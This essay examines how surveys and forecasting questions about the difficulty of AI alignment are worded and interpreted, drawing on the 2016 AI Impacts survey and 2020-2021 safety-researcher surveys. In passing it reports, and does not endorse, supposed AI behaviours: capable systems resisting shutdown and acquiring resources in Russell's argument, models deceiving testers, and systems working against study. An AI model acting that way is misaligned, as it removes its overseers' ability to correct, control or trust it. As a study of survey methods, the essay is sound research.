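# What surveys and forecasts about the difficulty of AI alignment measure

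## What "hard" can mean and how people answer survey questions

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about it. Since then, pollsters, academics and operators of forecasting sites have asked how hard the problem is, how valuable it is to work on, and whether anyone will solve it in time. People cite the answers as evidence about how dangerous advanced AI will be. But few of the questions define "hard", so two people who agree on every fact about alignment can answer them differently.

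Suppose two engineers both believe that a method for building aligned systems already exists, that it takes ten times the computing power of building an unaligned one, and that companies racing each other will not pay for it. One says alignment is hard, because the world will probably end up with unaligned systems. The other says it is not hard, because the method works and the companies are the problem. In a note written for a debate about the cost of alignment, Vivek Hebbar attributed almost exactly this second answer to people who think an aligned system needs between 1% and 100 times more computing power: "alignment isn't hard, the problem is incentives and competitiveness". Anyone tallying the two engineers' answers would record a disagreement about AI, although the engineers differ only in what they mean by "hard".

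People also mean different things by "alignment". *The problem with the word alignment* lists six problems that people in the field call "the Alignment Problem". One is getting a system to solve problems as its user or designer specified them, and another is ensuring that AI leads to good outcomes for society in the long run. Someone thinking of the first can point to current chatbots as evidence of a great deal of progress, while someone thinking of the second may doubt that any technical result could solve it. Some respondents also take alignment to mean agreement with human values in general, regardless of what a particular maker or user wants.

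### Seven meanings

At least seven meanings of "hard" turn up in arguments about alignment, and a different fact would make each one true.

| Meaning | Alignment is hard in this sense if... |
|---|---|
| Research difficulty | working out how to do it is a difficult technical problem, compared with others in AI or in science |
| Failure by default | AI would probably turn out misaligned if nobody made a special effort |
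| Effort needed | a solution takes a very large amount of work, time or money |
| Solved in time | no solution arrives before the AI systems that need it |
| Required reliability | an aligned system may almost never fail, or nobody can correct an early failure |
| Competitive cost | a developer gives up a lot of capability, speed or profit to make a system aligned |
| Solvable in principle | no solution exists, whatever the effort |

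Most people probably think of research difficulty first. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale for it with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP (a famous problem in the theory of computation) and impossible. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) put the removal of easily detected bad behaviour at the trivial or steam-engine end and called most current models "pretty well aligned". Hubinger still thought the Apollo range very possible for later systems, because once a model does work too complex for people to check, they lose the ground truth they now use to find and fix its faults. So a respondent who takes "hard" to mean research difficulty still has to decide which AI systems the question is about.

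Olah's scale only partly measures effort. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) tries to convert the scale's marks into person-years. It puts steam engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, rocketry up to the end of Apollo at roughly three and a half million, and P versus NP at 6,000 to 60,000. P versus NP sits above the other two on the scale, even though its total is close to that of steam engines. These numbers are very rough. A language model supplied most of them, and the P versus NP total depends on an admittedly arbitrary guess at how much of the work is finished. Still, the total for Apollo is at least fifty times larger than the one for P versus NP. A plausible explanation is that, past Apollo, the scale tracks how much a problem needs a new idea that money and staff cannot reliably produce, so a problem can rank as harder and still take less work.

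Saying that alignment will fail by default is also different from saying that it is hard to achieve. A boiler without a safety valve will sooner or later explode, but fitting a valve is routine work. Someone could likewise think that alignment is almost certain to fail by default but that the remedy is manageable, and Soares comes fairly close to this view in *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares expects that an AI's capabilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it trained on, and that by default its alignment will break down when they do. Yet Soares calls it "flatly false" that this pessimism comes from thinking alignment extraordinarily difficult on a technical level, and compares the task to mastering a scientific field, which humanity has done many times. The pessimism comes from a belief that almost nobody is working on the central parts of the problem,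 and that most people will not see the need until it is too late. Soares could therefore honestly answer either yes or no if asked only whether alignment is hard.

Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, takes nearly the opposite view of the default, arguing that alignment with users' intentions is "basically happening". Hubinger's assessment of current models is similar, but the title of Hubinger's essay is a warning. Much of their disagreement is about whether good behaviour in present systems will carry over to future ones.

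Whether alignment gets solved in time also depends on when the systems that need it arrive. A research programme that takes twenty years will finish in time if those systems are forty years away, but not if they are five years away. *How hard a problem is alignment* separates the amount of work left from the deadline. It guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done, then asks whether the rest will be finished in time and answers "Very likely not", given its author's expectations about superintelligence. Impressive news about AI capabilities can therefore move a survey respondent from "not hard" to "hard" without changing their beliefs about alignment research.

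The difficulty of alignment depends partly on how reliable a solution has to be. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If that is right, the problem is in one sense getting harder even though researchers are making progress.

People often express this worry by saying that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) shows that this phrase combines several claims. A disaster that must never happen must also not happen the first time, but that alone doesn't make it hard to avoid. For example, the first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could be poisoned, but drinking it safely is easy. People have also succeeded at complicated things on the first attempt,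 such as the Moon landing, by learning enough beforehand in lower-stakes settings. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry is that such settings will not teach developers enough about AI, perhaps because the systems will work against attempts to study them. Someone can accept that there is only one critical try and still think developers can learn enough beforehand.

People differ widely in what they count as safe. Soares is willing to call an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work) "safe" if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Many respondents would call that a catastrophic failure of alignment, and would consider most of the problem unsolved even if someone built such an AGI.

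The engineers at the beginning disagreed over how much competitiveness a developer loses by aligning a system, which the field usually calls the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax* describes its two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning a system and has no reason not to. With the maximum tax, aligning the system removes all of its performance, so alignment is "functionally impossible" even though a method exists. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike divides the tax into lost performance, development costs, and delay before release. He measures lost performance by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to make up for it. If the model must produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but that using ten or even a hundred times the computing could be acceptable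 for an AI that does alignment research and has no customers to lose.

The alignment tax can also be negative. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without this extra training. Human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But Leike expects such techniques to stop working on more capable models. So alignment can pay for itself commercially today while the research problem remains unsolved. It could also take decades of shared public research to find a method that costs each developer almost nothing to apply.

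The last of the seven meanings concerns whether a solution exists at all. Remmelt (2025), in *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?*, noticed that researchers often confidently assert in a single sentence that one does, sometimes with a loose analogy such as "humans can align with humans", and asked them what they meant. One reply defined a thing as possible in principle if it is in the space of possible mathematical things, whether or not humans can find it. On this definition, calling alignment "solvable" implies nothing about how much effort a solution would take or when it would arrive. In the subtitle of Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026), "But it increasingly looks solvable", the word seems to mean that people are likely to succeed. Of the seven meanings, this one has the strongest consequences for the rest, but only if no solution exists, because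 then none can arrive in time. The existence of a solution would leave the other questions open.

### From the question to the answer

In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) divide answering a survey question into four steps, an account that is now standard in survey psychology. Respondents first interpret the question, and may do so differently if a key word is undefined. They then recall relevant beliefs and feelings, usually only a sample that over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily. Next they combine these into a judgment, weighing some more heavily than others. Finally, they fit the judgment to one of the options, and may adjust it to agree with their earlier answers or to look respectable. There is little direct evidence that people go through the steps in this order, so the account is best used to identify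 where errors can arise.

Respondents interpret "hard" at the first step, comprehension. Effortmark's *Book review* summarises a later version of the account, which breaks comprehension into smaller tasks, including "Link key terms to relevant concepts". A respondent who links "hard" to failure by default will go on to recall cases of models deceiving their testers, while one who links it to competitive cost will recall how safety training affects a product. They will then base their judgments on different evidence.

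Respondents are also unlikely to notice that the question is ambiguous. According to Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, people who meet an expression with several interpretations apparently pick one and revise it only if it leads somewhere implausible or incomprehensible. They then discard the original words and keep the interpretation. None of the seven meanings makes "How hard is alignment?" sound absurd, so respondents have little reason to reconsider the one they picked, and their recorded answers don't show which one it was.

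Tourangeau and Rasinski demonstrated the effect by asking people whether they favoured the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. Support was 27.5% when a block of questions about inflation came immediately before, 8.8% when the same questions were scattered through the questionnaire, and 12.5% after neutral questions. The block seems to have led people to assume that the bill was meant to reduce inflation. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, wording that made the issue clear removed the effect, which is good evidence that the effect came from how people interpreted the question. The parallel with alignment is imperfect, because most respondents had never heard of the bill, while an AI researcher may know several meanings of "hard" and have to choose one. But neighbouring questions could plausibly guide that choice too. For example, a researcher who has just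 read a page about human extinction may well take "hard" to mean that alignment is likely to fail.

A survey question can be ambiguous or vague. A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "hard" does in the table. It is vague if, within one meaning, there is no sharp line where it starts to apply. Even if "hard" means the effort needed, it is unclear whether 30,000 person-years is enough to count as hard. Vagueness does limited harm to an average because people draw the line in different places but are all judging the same quantity. Averaging answers to an ambiguous question mixes different quantities, and asking more people does not separate them. "Solved" can be both ambiguous and vague. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith calls the usual standard "quite hazy" and recalls once picturing systems to which people would happily hand almost any amount of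 power. Carlsmith now prefers a lower standard, which includes getting "some significant portion" of the benefits of superintelligent AI. The two standards are different meanings of "solved", and the word "significant" makes the lower one vague.

The four-step account assumes that respondents are trying. Krosnick uses the term satisficing, borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon, for settling on an answer that is good enough. In the weak form, people go through all four steps carelessly. In the strong form, they skip recall and judgment and choose whatever looks reasonable, such as the first acceptable option, the middle of the scale or "don't know". Satisficing is more likely when the question is difficult and when the respondent has less ability or motivation. AI experts should have the ability, but a question is difficult if they must first work out what it means, and their motivation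 may be low late in a long questionnaire. A cluster of answers at the midpoint could therefore reflect moderate opinions or fatigue. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, accepts satisficing as a useful supplement to the four-step account, which had neglected motivation.

Careful respondents can also answer a different question from the one a survey asks, which psychologists call response substitution. In an example from Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions*, a diner who wants to complain about a restaurant's service gives the food a bad rating because the survey asks about the food. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) attribute a 2017 Alabama poll result to response substitution. After allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore, 29% of 575 registered voters said that the allegations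 made them more likely to support him. On Graham and Coppock's interpretation, these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. In their own experiments, people who could first state their level of support for something then reported much less exaggerated changes in that support.

A general feeling about AI could work in the same way, even when the survey defines "hard" clearly. Someone frightened by AI may express that fear by rating alignment as hard, and someone who thinks the whole subject is hype may express that view by rating it as easy or unimportant. One sign of this substitution would be that the same people give similar answers to questions about, say, how much alignment hurts competitiveness and how difficult the research is, though they might also sincerely believe that alignment is hard in both senses.

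### Survey items and forecasting questions

A survey item, meaning a single question with its answer options, can leave all of this unsettled and still produce a percentage. A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as "yes", by what date, and who judges, because somebody eventually has to decide who was right. "Will researchers solve alignment by 2035?" is a usable survey item, but to make it a forecasting question the writer has to name an observable event, such as a ruling by a specified panel that the problem is solved. That event is a proxy, or stand-in, for what people want to know.

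The rule gives forecasters a common target and a reason to read the wording closely, particularly when points or money depend on it. But the panel might declare success too early or never meet. A good forecaster allows for both possibilities, so the resulting probability is partly a prediction about the panel.

Some of the seven meanings are easier to turn into forecasting questions than others. A question about competitive cost could be resolved by measuring the difference in computing between two models. A question about effort needed could be resolved by counting researchers or dollars, provided that someone can say when the work is finished. Solvability in principle could be resolved if someone found a solution or proved that none exists, but a deadline that passed with neither would leave the question open. Failure by default is the hardest to turn into a question because it concerns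 a world in which nobody makes a special effort to align AI. People are already making that effort, so no future event will show directly what would have happened without it.

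## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, with three academic collaborators, asked machine learning researchers how hard they thought the alignment problem was. The question did not define "hard" and came near the end of a questionnaire mostly about when AI would reach various abilities. AI Impacts used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so all three sets of results depend on how respondents understood it.

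### Who answered

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report contacting 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, two of the most prestigious in machine learning. Of these, 352 (21%) responded. The team kept its invitations vague because people with strong views about AI risk might have been keener to take part. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, recalls that the emails probably mentioned only "progress in the field" and a payment.

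The team also looked up public information about its respondents and 399 non-respondents. The non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 versus 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 versus 8.6). Grace and colleagues call these differences small, and neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the non-respondents had different opinions about alignment.

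Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, so far fewer than 352 people may have answered any particular one. The published table gives no count for the alignment items. Counts for other randomised items range from 24 for a question about a computer game to 232 for one about an intelligence explosion. One alignment result is 1.4%, which would be one person in about 70, two in about 140 or three in about 210. A reported share of 33% has a margin of error of about eleven percentage points with 70 answers and about six with 210, so differences of a few points between answer options mean very little.

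### Russell's argument and the three items

Respondents first read an excerpt from an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. Russell wrote it for a discussion on the website Edge about *The Myth Of AI* (2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the fear of a machine takeover a mythology that distracts people from practical dangers. Edge's editor had invited comments of up to 500 words. The survey used the excerpt to represent the alignment problem, although Russell had not written it to define a research problem.

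AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the excerpt. Russell's main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, whether or not it is conscious. "Quality" here means how well the expected results score on the machine's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Russell sees two difficulties. The utility function may not match human values, which are hard to define. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it with its assigned task.

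Russell adds that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if a system runs a factory and its objective covers only output and cost, it will let river pollution rise to whatever level saves the most money. Russell compares this to the stories of the genie and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for and regret it.

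In shortening Russell's original text, the survey team cut a clause, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, in which he writes that the utility function is "presumably, specified by the human designer". That clause makes the problem look like one of writing good instructions, and its removal left respondents to decide for themselves where a machine's goals come from. The excerpt also ended before Russell's proposed remedy, to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". Both versions concern alignment in the broad sense, with human values in general.

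Respondents then answered three questions. The importance question was "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" The value question was "How valuable is it to work on this problem today ..." The difficulty question was "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" The table gives the answer options as respondents saw them, with the 2016 results.

| Importance | Value today | Difficulty |
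|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem: 11% | Much less valuable: 22% | Much easier: 7% |
| No, not an important problem: 19% | Less valuable: 41% | Easier: 19% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem: 31% | As valuable as other problems: 28% | As hard as other problems: 42% |
| Yes, a very important problem: 34% | More valuable: 7% | Harder: 23% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field: 5% | Much more valuable: 1.4% | Much harder: 10% |

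A third of respondents rated the problem harder than other problems in AI, about a quarter rated it easier, and the largest group rated it equally hard. In 2022 and 2023, 57% answered "harder" or "much harder".

### The difficulty item, phrase by phrase

"This problem" refers to the problem in Russell's argument, but the excerpt can be read as describing several. One respondent might take the problem to be specifying what humans value. Russell had just called those values "very difficult to pin down", which strongly hints at an answer. Another might take it to be stopping a capable system from protecting itself and gathering resources. In 2016, a researcher who thought an off switch would deal with this could have answered "easier", while one who thought almost any goal would lead to such behaviour could have answered "much harder".

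Russell's point about neglected variables would have been more familiar. People who train models often find that a model has scored well on the measured objective by doing badly at something they forgot to measure, and some would call this an ordinary engineering nuisance. Anyone who took "this problem" to mean the whole argument had to judge all of these points together, for systems far more capable than any that existed.

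The 11% who said that the argument did not point at a real problem also had no clear answer to choose. AI Impacts lists no "don't know" or "does not apply" option, so someone who saw nothing to solve could reasonably have ticked "much easier", picked the middle option or skipped the question. Some of the 7% who answered "much easier" may have meant that the problem did not exist, rather than that it had a simple solution.

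The phrase "other problems in AI" is at least as vague. A researcher could compare alignment with their current project, with the famous open problems of their subfield, or with building human-level AI. Depending on the comparison, someone who thinks alignment would take twenty years of work might call it much harder than improving a speech recogniser or easier than building a machine that can do everything people do.

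The questionnaire itself may have influenced which "other problems" respondents compared safety with. Shortly before the safety questions, each respondent estimated when AI would manage four tasks drawn at random from a list of 32. Among the half of the sample that gave dates, the median estimate for when AI would have an even chance of success was 3 years for winning the World Series of Poker, 4 years for beating the best Angry Birds players, and 50 years for proving publishable mathematical theorems. Respondents who had just considered poker and Angry Birds may have had easier problems in mind than those who had just considered theorems. No analysis shows that this changed the answers, but Tourangeau and Rasinski's work on how neighbouring questions affect answers makes it plausible.

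The scale is relative, so it doesn't measure absolute difficulty either. The 42% who chose "as hard as other problems" could include people who think AI research is routine and people who think every open problem in it will take a century. Some may have chosen that answer only because it was the midpoint.

Of the seven meanings of "hard" set out earlier, research difficulty fits this item most naturally, because respondents have to compare the problem with other research problems. It would be odd to ask whether machine translation goes wrong "by default", or how much competitiveness a company loses by solving it. This is a strength of the item, but respondents also need a deadline, an amount of effort and a standard of success to judge research difficulty, and the item gives none of these.

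A researcher might think that a few hundred people could, within ten years, teach a household robot enough about human values to be safe, but that nobody will ever prove that a superintelligent machine shares those values. For this researcher, the problem is moderately difficult if the goal is a safe household robot, but it may be impossible if the goal is provable alignment, which is Russell's own standard. The respondents never saw that standard, so the researcher could defend almost any answer on the scale.

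### What "valuable today" combines

The value item also leaves "problem" and the comparison set undefined, and it adds a judgment about priorities. The value of working on a problem depends on how much is at stake, whether more work would help, how many people are already working on it, and whether now is the right time. Respondents could answer "less valuable" because of any one of these.

Timing is probably a large part of it. Among respondents who gave a date for an even chance of human-level AI, the median was 40 years away. A researcher who expects that might think alignment is vitally important but prefer to wait until someone knows what advanced systems will look like. Another might be pessimistic about making progress on alignment. Discussing a separate question about how good or bad the effects of advanced AI would be, Grace warns that people who expect a terrible outcome may not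 support safety research, because they may think the situation is hopeless. A third researcher might think the problem is real but expect companies to solve it while making useful products.

People who agree that alignment is hard can give opposite answers about the value of working on it. One might think a very hard problem needs an early start, while another might prefer to work on something else because a year of effort would achieve so little. It is therefore risky to infer beliefs about difficulty from answers to the value item, or the other way round.

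"Valuable" also leaves unclear who would benefit. Most readers would probably think of society or science. But a doctoral student choosing a topic might think of publications, and in 2016 the alignment of advanced AI was a risky topic for someone who needed to publish.

### How AI Impacts presented the answers

The paper by Grace and colleagues gives the three results only in a supplementary table, with slightly altered labels. "Very important" became "important", and "other problems in AI" became "other problems in the field", which a reader might take to mean machine learning. Anyone who works only from the paper will not see the exact questions that people answered.

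Grace (2017) gave the results more prominence in a blog post, *Some survey results!*, which described "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". As evidence, it reported that two thirds of researchers thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, and that a third thought it was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. The post's list of main results did not mention the difficulty item.

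Both figures are fair summaries of the table, but both count the middle option as support. The importance scale has three versions of "yes" and two of "no", so its middle option is already a "yes". 31% chose that option, 39% chose a stronger "yes", and 30% said no. On the value item, 28% chose "as valuable as other problems", and they make up most of the third counted as support. The post could have reported the same answers by saying that 63% thought the problem less valuable to work on than others, which sounds like the opposite finding. The difficulty answers can also be summarized in two ways: 75% rated the problem at least as hard as others, while 33% rated it harder.

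The wording of the importance item also makes the claim of broad support harder to defend. An argument can point at an important problem even if some of its premises are false. A researcher could doubt that every capable system will seek resources and still think Russell was right that badly specified objectives cause trouble. Respondents could also agree that the problem is important without agreeing that people should work on it now. The value item comes much closer to measuring that second judgment, and on it only about 8% of respondents placed the problem above others in AI.

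The post has better evidence for part of its claim. In a separate item, the team asked how much society should prioritise "AI safety research" compared with how much it already did, and 48% wanted more. This is compatible with the low ratings on the value item, because the definition of safety research included policy work and making algorithms easier to interpret, as well as long-term risks. The existing priority was also low enough in 2016 that someone could want it raised and still think most other problems in AI more valuable. There is therefore good evidence of support among these respondents for more safety research in general, but support for work on Russell's problem in particular is much weaker.

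### Forty years or ninety

The survey contains strong evidence that wording affected respondents' answers, although this evidence comes from the questions about dates. Most participants estimated when the world would have high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable (full automation of labour). Since an occupation is made up of tasks, AI Impacts argues that HLMI cannot logically arrive before full automation. Yet the median estimate for an even chance of HLMI was 40 years away, compared with 90 years for full automation.

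The gap was larger still among people who gave probabilities for fixed dates. Their median probability of reaching the milestone within twenty years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. Grace and colleagues also combined each person's answers into a probability curve and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% at 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation.

Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups also answered different questions beforehand. Before estimating full automation of occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made complete automation seem further off. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands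 of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the gap again in the later surveys and still could not explain it. They suggest that some people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not tasks, or may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, even though they are told to consider only feasibility.

A second comparison, within the HLMI question, is cleaner because the event stays the same. When the team asked some respondents when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was in 40 years. When it asked others for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. If the two groups held the same views and answered consistently, the second figure should have been about 50%. This is a framing effect in the strict sense, a change in answers caused by wording that should make no difference.

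The team asked the difficulty question in only one wording, so there is no comparable test of how wording affects the answers. The size of the HLMI gap can't be applied to this question, because a guess about a distant date can double without seeming strange to the person making it, while a rating on a five-point scale can move only a few steps. Some wording changes have no detectable effect. In 2023 the team added research on bias and fairness to the examples of AI safety research shown to some respondents, and found no significant difference, among 1,329 people, in how much they wanted society to prioritize AI safety research.

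Answers to the HLMI question depended heavily on how the team asked it, even though it had a written definition and an explicit instruction to think about feasibility. The difficulty item had neither. Explanations similar to those suggested for the HLMI gap could apply to it too. People may have pictured different things when they read "this problem", and the tasks they had just considered may have changed what they compared the problem with. It would be surprising if a version that named one problem, one comparison and one standard of success produced the same 33%, but the 2016 data don't show whether the figure would go up or down.

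## Asking safety researchers about failure with and without more effort, 2020 and 2021

Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate a problem without telling them how much work on it to assume. In 2020 and 2021, people closer to alignment research asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe and tried, with mixed success, to specify how much safety research the world would do first.

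### Catastrophe with and without the alignment community

In November 2020, a poll on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, let readers give probabilities for a series of questions about AGI. One question was "Will AGI cause an existential catastrophe?", meaning human extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Readers were to assume that everyone then working on alignment would continue. Another question added the words "without additional intervention from the AI Alignment research community", which meant that everyone in the community, from the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind to independent researchers, stopped all work directly aimed at safety on the day of the poll.

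A pair like this is useful because a single probability can come from opposite beliefs about alignment. Here are three invented respondents.

| Respondent | Risk if the community stops | Risk if it continues | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 22% | 20% | AI is fairly safe by default |
| Ben | 90% | 20% | AI fails by default, but researchers will probably fix it |
| Carla | 90% | 85% | AI fails by default, and researchers will probably not fix it |

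Ann and Ben would give the same answer to an ordinary question about the risk, although only Ben thinks alignment fails by default. The gap alone would also be misleading, because Ann and Carla both have a gap of a few points but for different reasons. Ann thinks there is little to prevent, while Carla thinks the work will probably not succeed.

The participants who discussed their answers were mostly somewhere between Ben and Carla. One put the chance of catastrophe at 93% if the community stopped and 53% if it continued, and another gave 70% and 40%. A reader objected to the first pair, which implies that the community has a 43% chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, since 40 of the 93 points disappear. It also leaves only a 7% chance of avoiding catastrophe without the community, even counting the efforts of the engineers who build the systems and the possibility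 that the worry is mistaken. The reader found this hard to believe, because making a system do what its builders want is part of making it useful. The participant kept the 7%, expecting any effort outside the community to be smaller and half-hearted, but allowed that the 53% might be too optimistic. These answers are weak evidence about what researchers in general believed, because they come from a few people who chose to discuss them, on a site where everyone could see everyone else's numbers.

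Even this pair does not fully isolate failure by default, because developers would still make some effort to align their systems if the community stopped work. At least two participants overlooked this at first. The one who gave 70% lowered it to 60% after noticing that only the existing community would stop. The other had pictured a world in which nobody cared about safety, and also moved to a lower figure. The answers also depend on whether AGI arrives. One participant said their estimate was not higher partly because an AI winter or some other disaster might prevent AGI.

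Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, had asked specialists a similar pair of questions in August 2020. They invited 135 researchers, mostly at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%. It rose to 32% if people sympathetic to longtermism, effective altruism or rationality put no further work or money into AI safety and governance. These three overlapping movements have a strong interest in AI risk. If the same people answered both questions, respondents on average expected those efforts to reduce the risk by nine percentage points. The medians were 10% and 25%, but the 15-point gap between them isn't necessarily the reduction a typical respondent expected. The nine points also include the effect of governance work, so they don't show how tractable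 respondents thought the technical problem was.

### Ten thousand researchers for 200 years

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, asked specialists to imagine more effort instead of less. He published the questions, answers and comments in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021).

For both items, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future's total value would end up "drastically less than it could have been". The stated cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the research item and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the intentions item.

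Bensinger attached three notes. One defined technical safety research as good-quality work on getting highly capable AI to produce reliably beneficial long-term outcomes, which is alignment in the broad sense. In another, he explained that "not enough" meant compared with a nearly identical world that makes "a huge civilizational effort" on technical safety, not with one in which God hands humanity a perfect program. He suggested imagining a technology for running human minds on computers that lets ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers work on safety for 200 years, as they experience them, well before AGI arrives, without changing anything else about the world. That is two million researcher-years, somewhat less than the three and a half million person-years that *How hard a problem is alignment* assigns to rocketry up to the end of Apollo.

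On this definition, the research item counts only the catastrophes that two million researcher-years would prevent, which makes it an odd measure of difficulty. Respondents should give a low probability if they think alignment is easy, because the world will manage without the extra effort, but also if they think it is impossible, because the extra effort would not help. High answers come from people who think alignment is too hard for the effort humanity will make but not for an effort of this size.

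The intentions item covers misalignment whether or not research could prevent it. Bensinger had planned to ask only the research item and added the intentions item when Carl Shulman, another researcher, proposed something like it. The remaining note explained that someone might answer the two differently because they expect a lot of risk from misalignment even after a huge effort. If everyone read the items this way, the gap between a person's answers would be roughly the risk that the ten thousand researchers could not remove. Neither item measures failure by default, because respondents had to allow for the safety work they expected people to actually do.

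### The answers

The survey went to about 117 people: MIRI's research team, some people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff working on long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The total is approximate, partly because a contact at OpenAI had to guess how many of the 85 people in a chat channel worked on such topics. Forty-four people (38%) replied. Seventeen of them gave no affiliation, and none of the others named DeepMind.

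The mean answers were about 30% on the research item and 40% on the intentions item, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Individual answers ran from about 2% to 98% on both. The five respondents who named MIRI averaged 70% and 80%, while the 22 who named another organisation averaged 19% and 28%. Bensinger warned that some respondents may have been influenced by knowing who had written the survey or by having followed the online argument that prompted it.

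Of the 43 respondents who gave a single number for each item, 29 gave a higher number for intentions, nine gave the same number for both, and five gave a higher number for research. Twenty-five people's answers were within five percentage points of each other, and the twelve with gaps of 20 points or more account for over four fifths of the difference between the means. If respondents distinguished between the two items, their answers suggest that most of them thought an effort on the scale Bensinger described would prevent nearly all misalignment catastrophes. However, one who answered 10% to both admitted to "not thinking too hard about the difference between the two questions".

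Round-number answers also made one result sensitive to the exact threshold. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the research item. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted the description (58%) did so, which Bensinger took partly as a sign that the field had changed and partly as a reason to doubt the original claim. But five of the other eight answered exactly 10%, so with a threshold of "at least 10%" the share would have been 84% and the prediction would have held.

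### What respondents thought the items meant

Bensinger published substantive comments from 19 respondents, most of them about interpretation.

Several comments concerned research that succeeds but goes unused. One respondent, who gave 68% on the research item, counted cases where some people do enough research but others don't know about it, don't care or apply it badly. Another excluded such cases and answered 10% on the research item but 12% on the intentions item, because the builders of AGI "might not follow what the technical research says to do". A third respondent gave answers as far apart as 20% and 50% because they treated work on deployment as separate from technical research.

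The respondent who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the gap: developers might implement a solution badly or not at all, alignment might always reduce capability so that competition leads to disaster, and alignment might be impossible. The last two are competitive cost and solvability in principle from the list of seven meanings. The 40-point gap includes both, and the two percentages don't show how much each contributes.

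The note about ten thousand researchers did not specify whether they would also build the AGI. One respondent gave only 15% on the research item because they imagined the researchers writing a blueprint and handing it to developers who might ignore it. If the researchers spent the 200 years building the system themselves, this respondent would have been much more optimistic about the imagined world. The respondent would then have attributed more of the risk in our own world to missing research and answered about 30%, the same as on the intentions item.

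The phrase "what the people deploying them wanted/intended" was also hard to interpret. Deployers may want something harmful, in which case the future could go better if the AI disobeys them. One respondent who noticed this answered 56%, treating the item as if it were about AI doing things that are bad for the future overall, but would have answered 38% if taking it literally. Another, who answered 96%, thought many deployers would not care what happened, but counted the resulting deaths as unintended because these deployers would still, on some level, have expected something better. Without that assumption, this respondent's answer was about 85%. Respondents also disagreed about which wants count. One who answered 70% thought a lot depended on whether the phrase meant people's current values or the values they would hold after reflection. Another, who answered 50%, included worlds where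 human preferences are so incoherent that the most an AI can do is shape them into something arbitrary and then satisfy them.

The phrase "drastically less than it could have been" covers both human extinction and a wonderful future that could have been far more wonderful. One respondent, who gave 20% on both items, was "trying to split the difference" between these. Another gave 50% on the intentions item after including futures in which nobody ever develops AI advanced enough to get close to the best outcome, which lose value without any misaligned AI. On the most plausible narrow reading, that respondent's answer fell to about 15%. In the discussion afterwards, Bensinger was willing to call the loss of even 10% of the future's value an existential catastrophe, while others took the term to mean losing most of it. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because most AI catastrophes would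 destroy nearly everything anyway, but agreed that a number would have been better.

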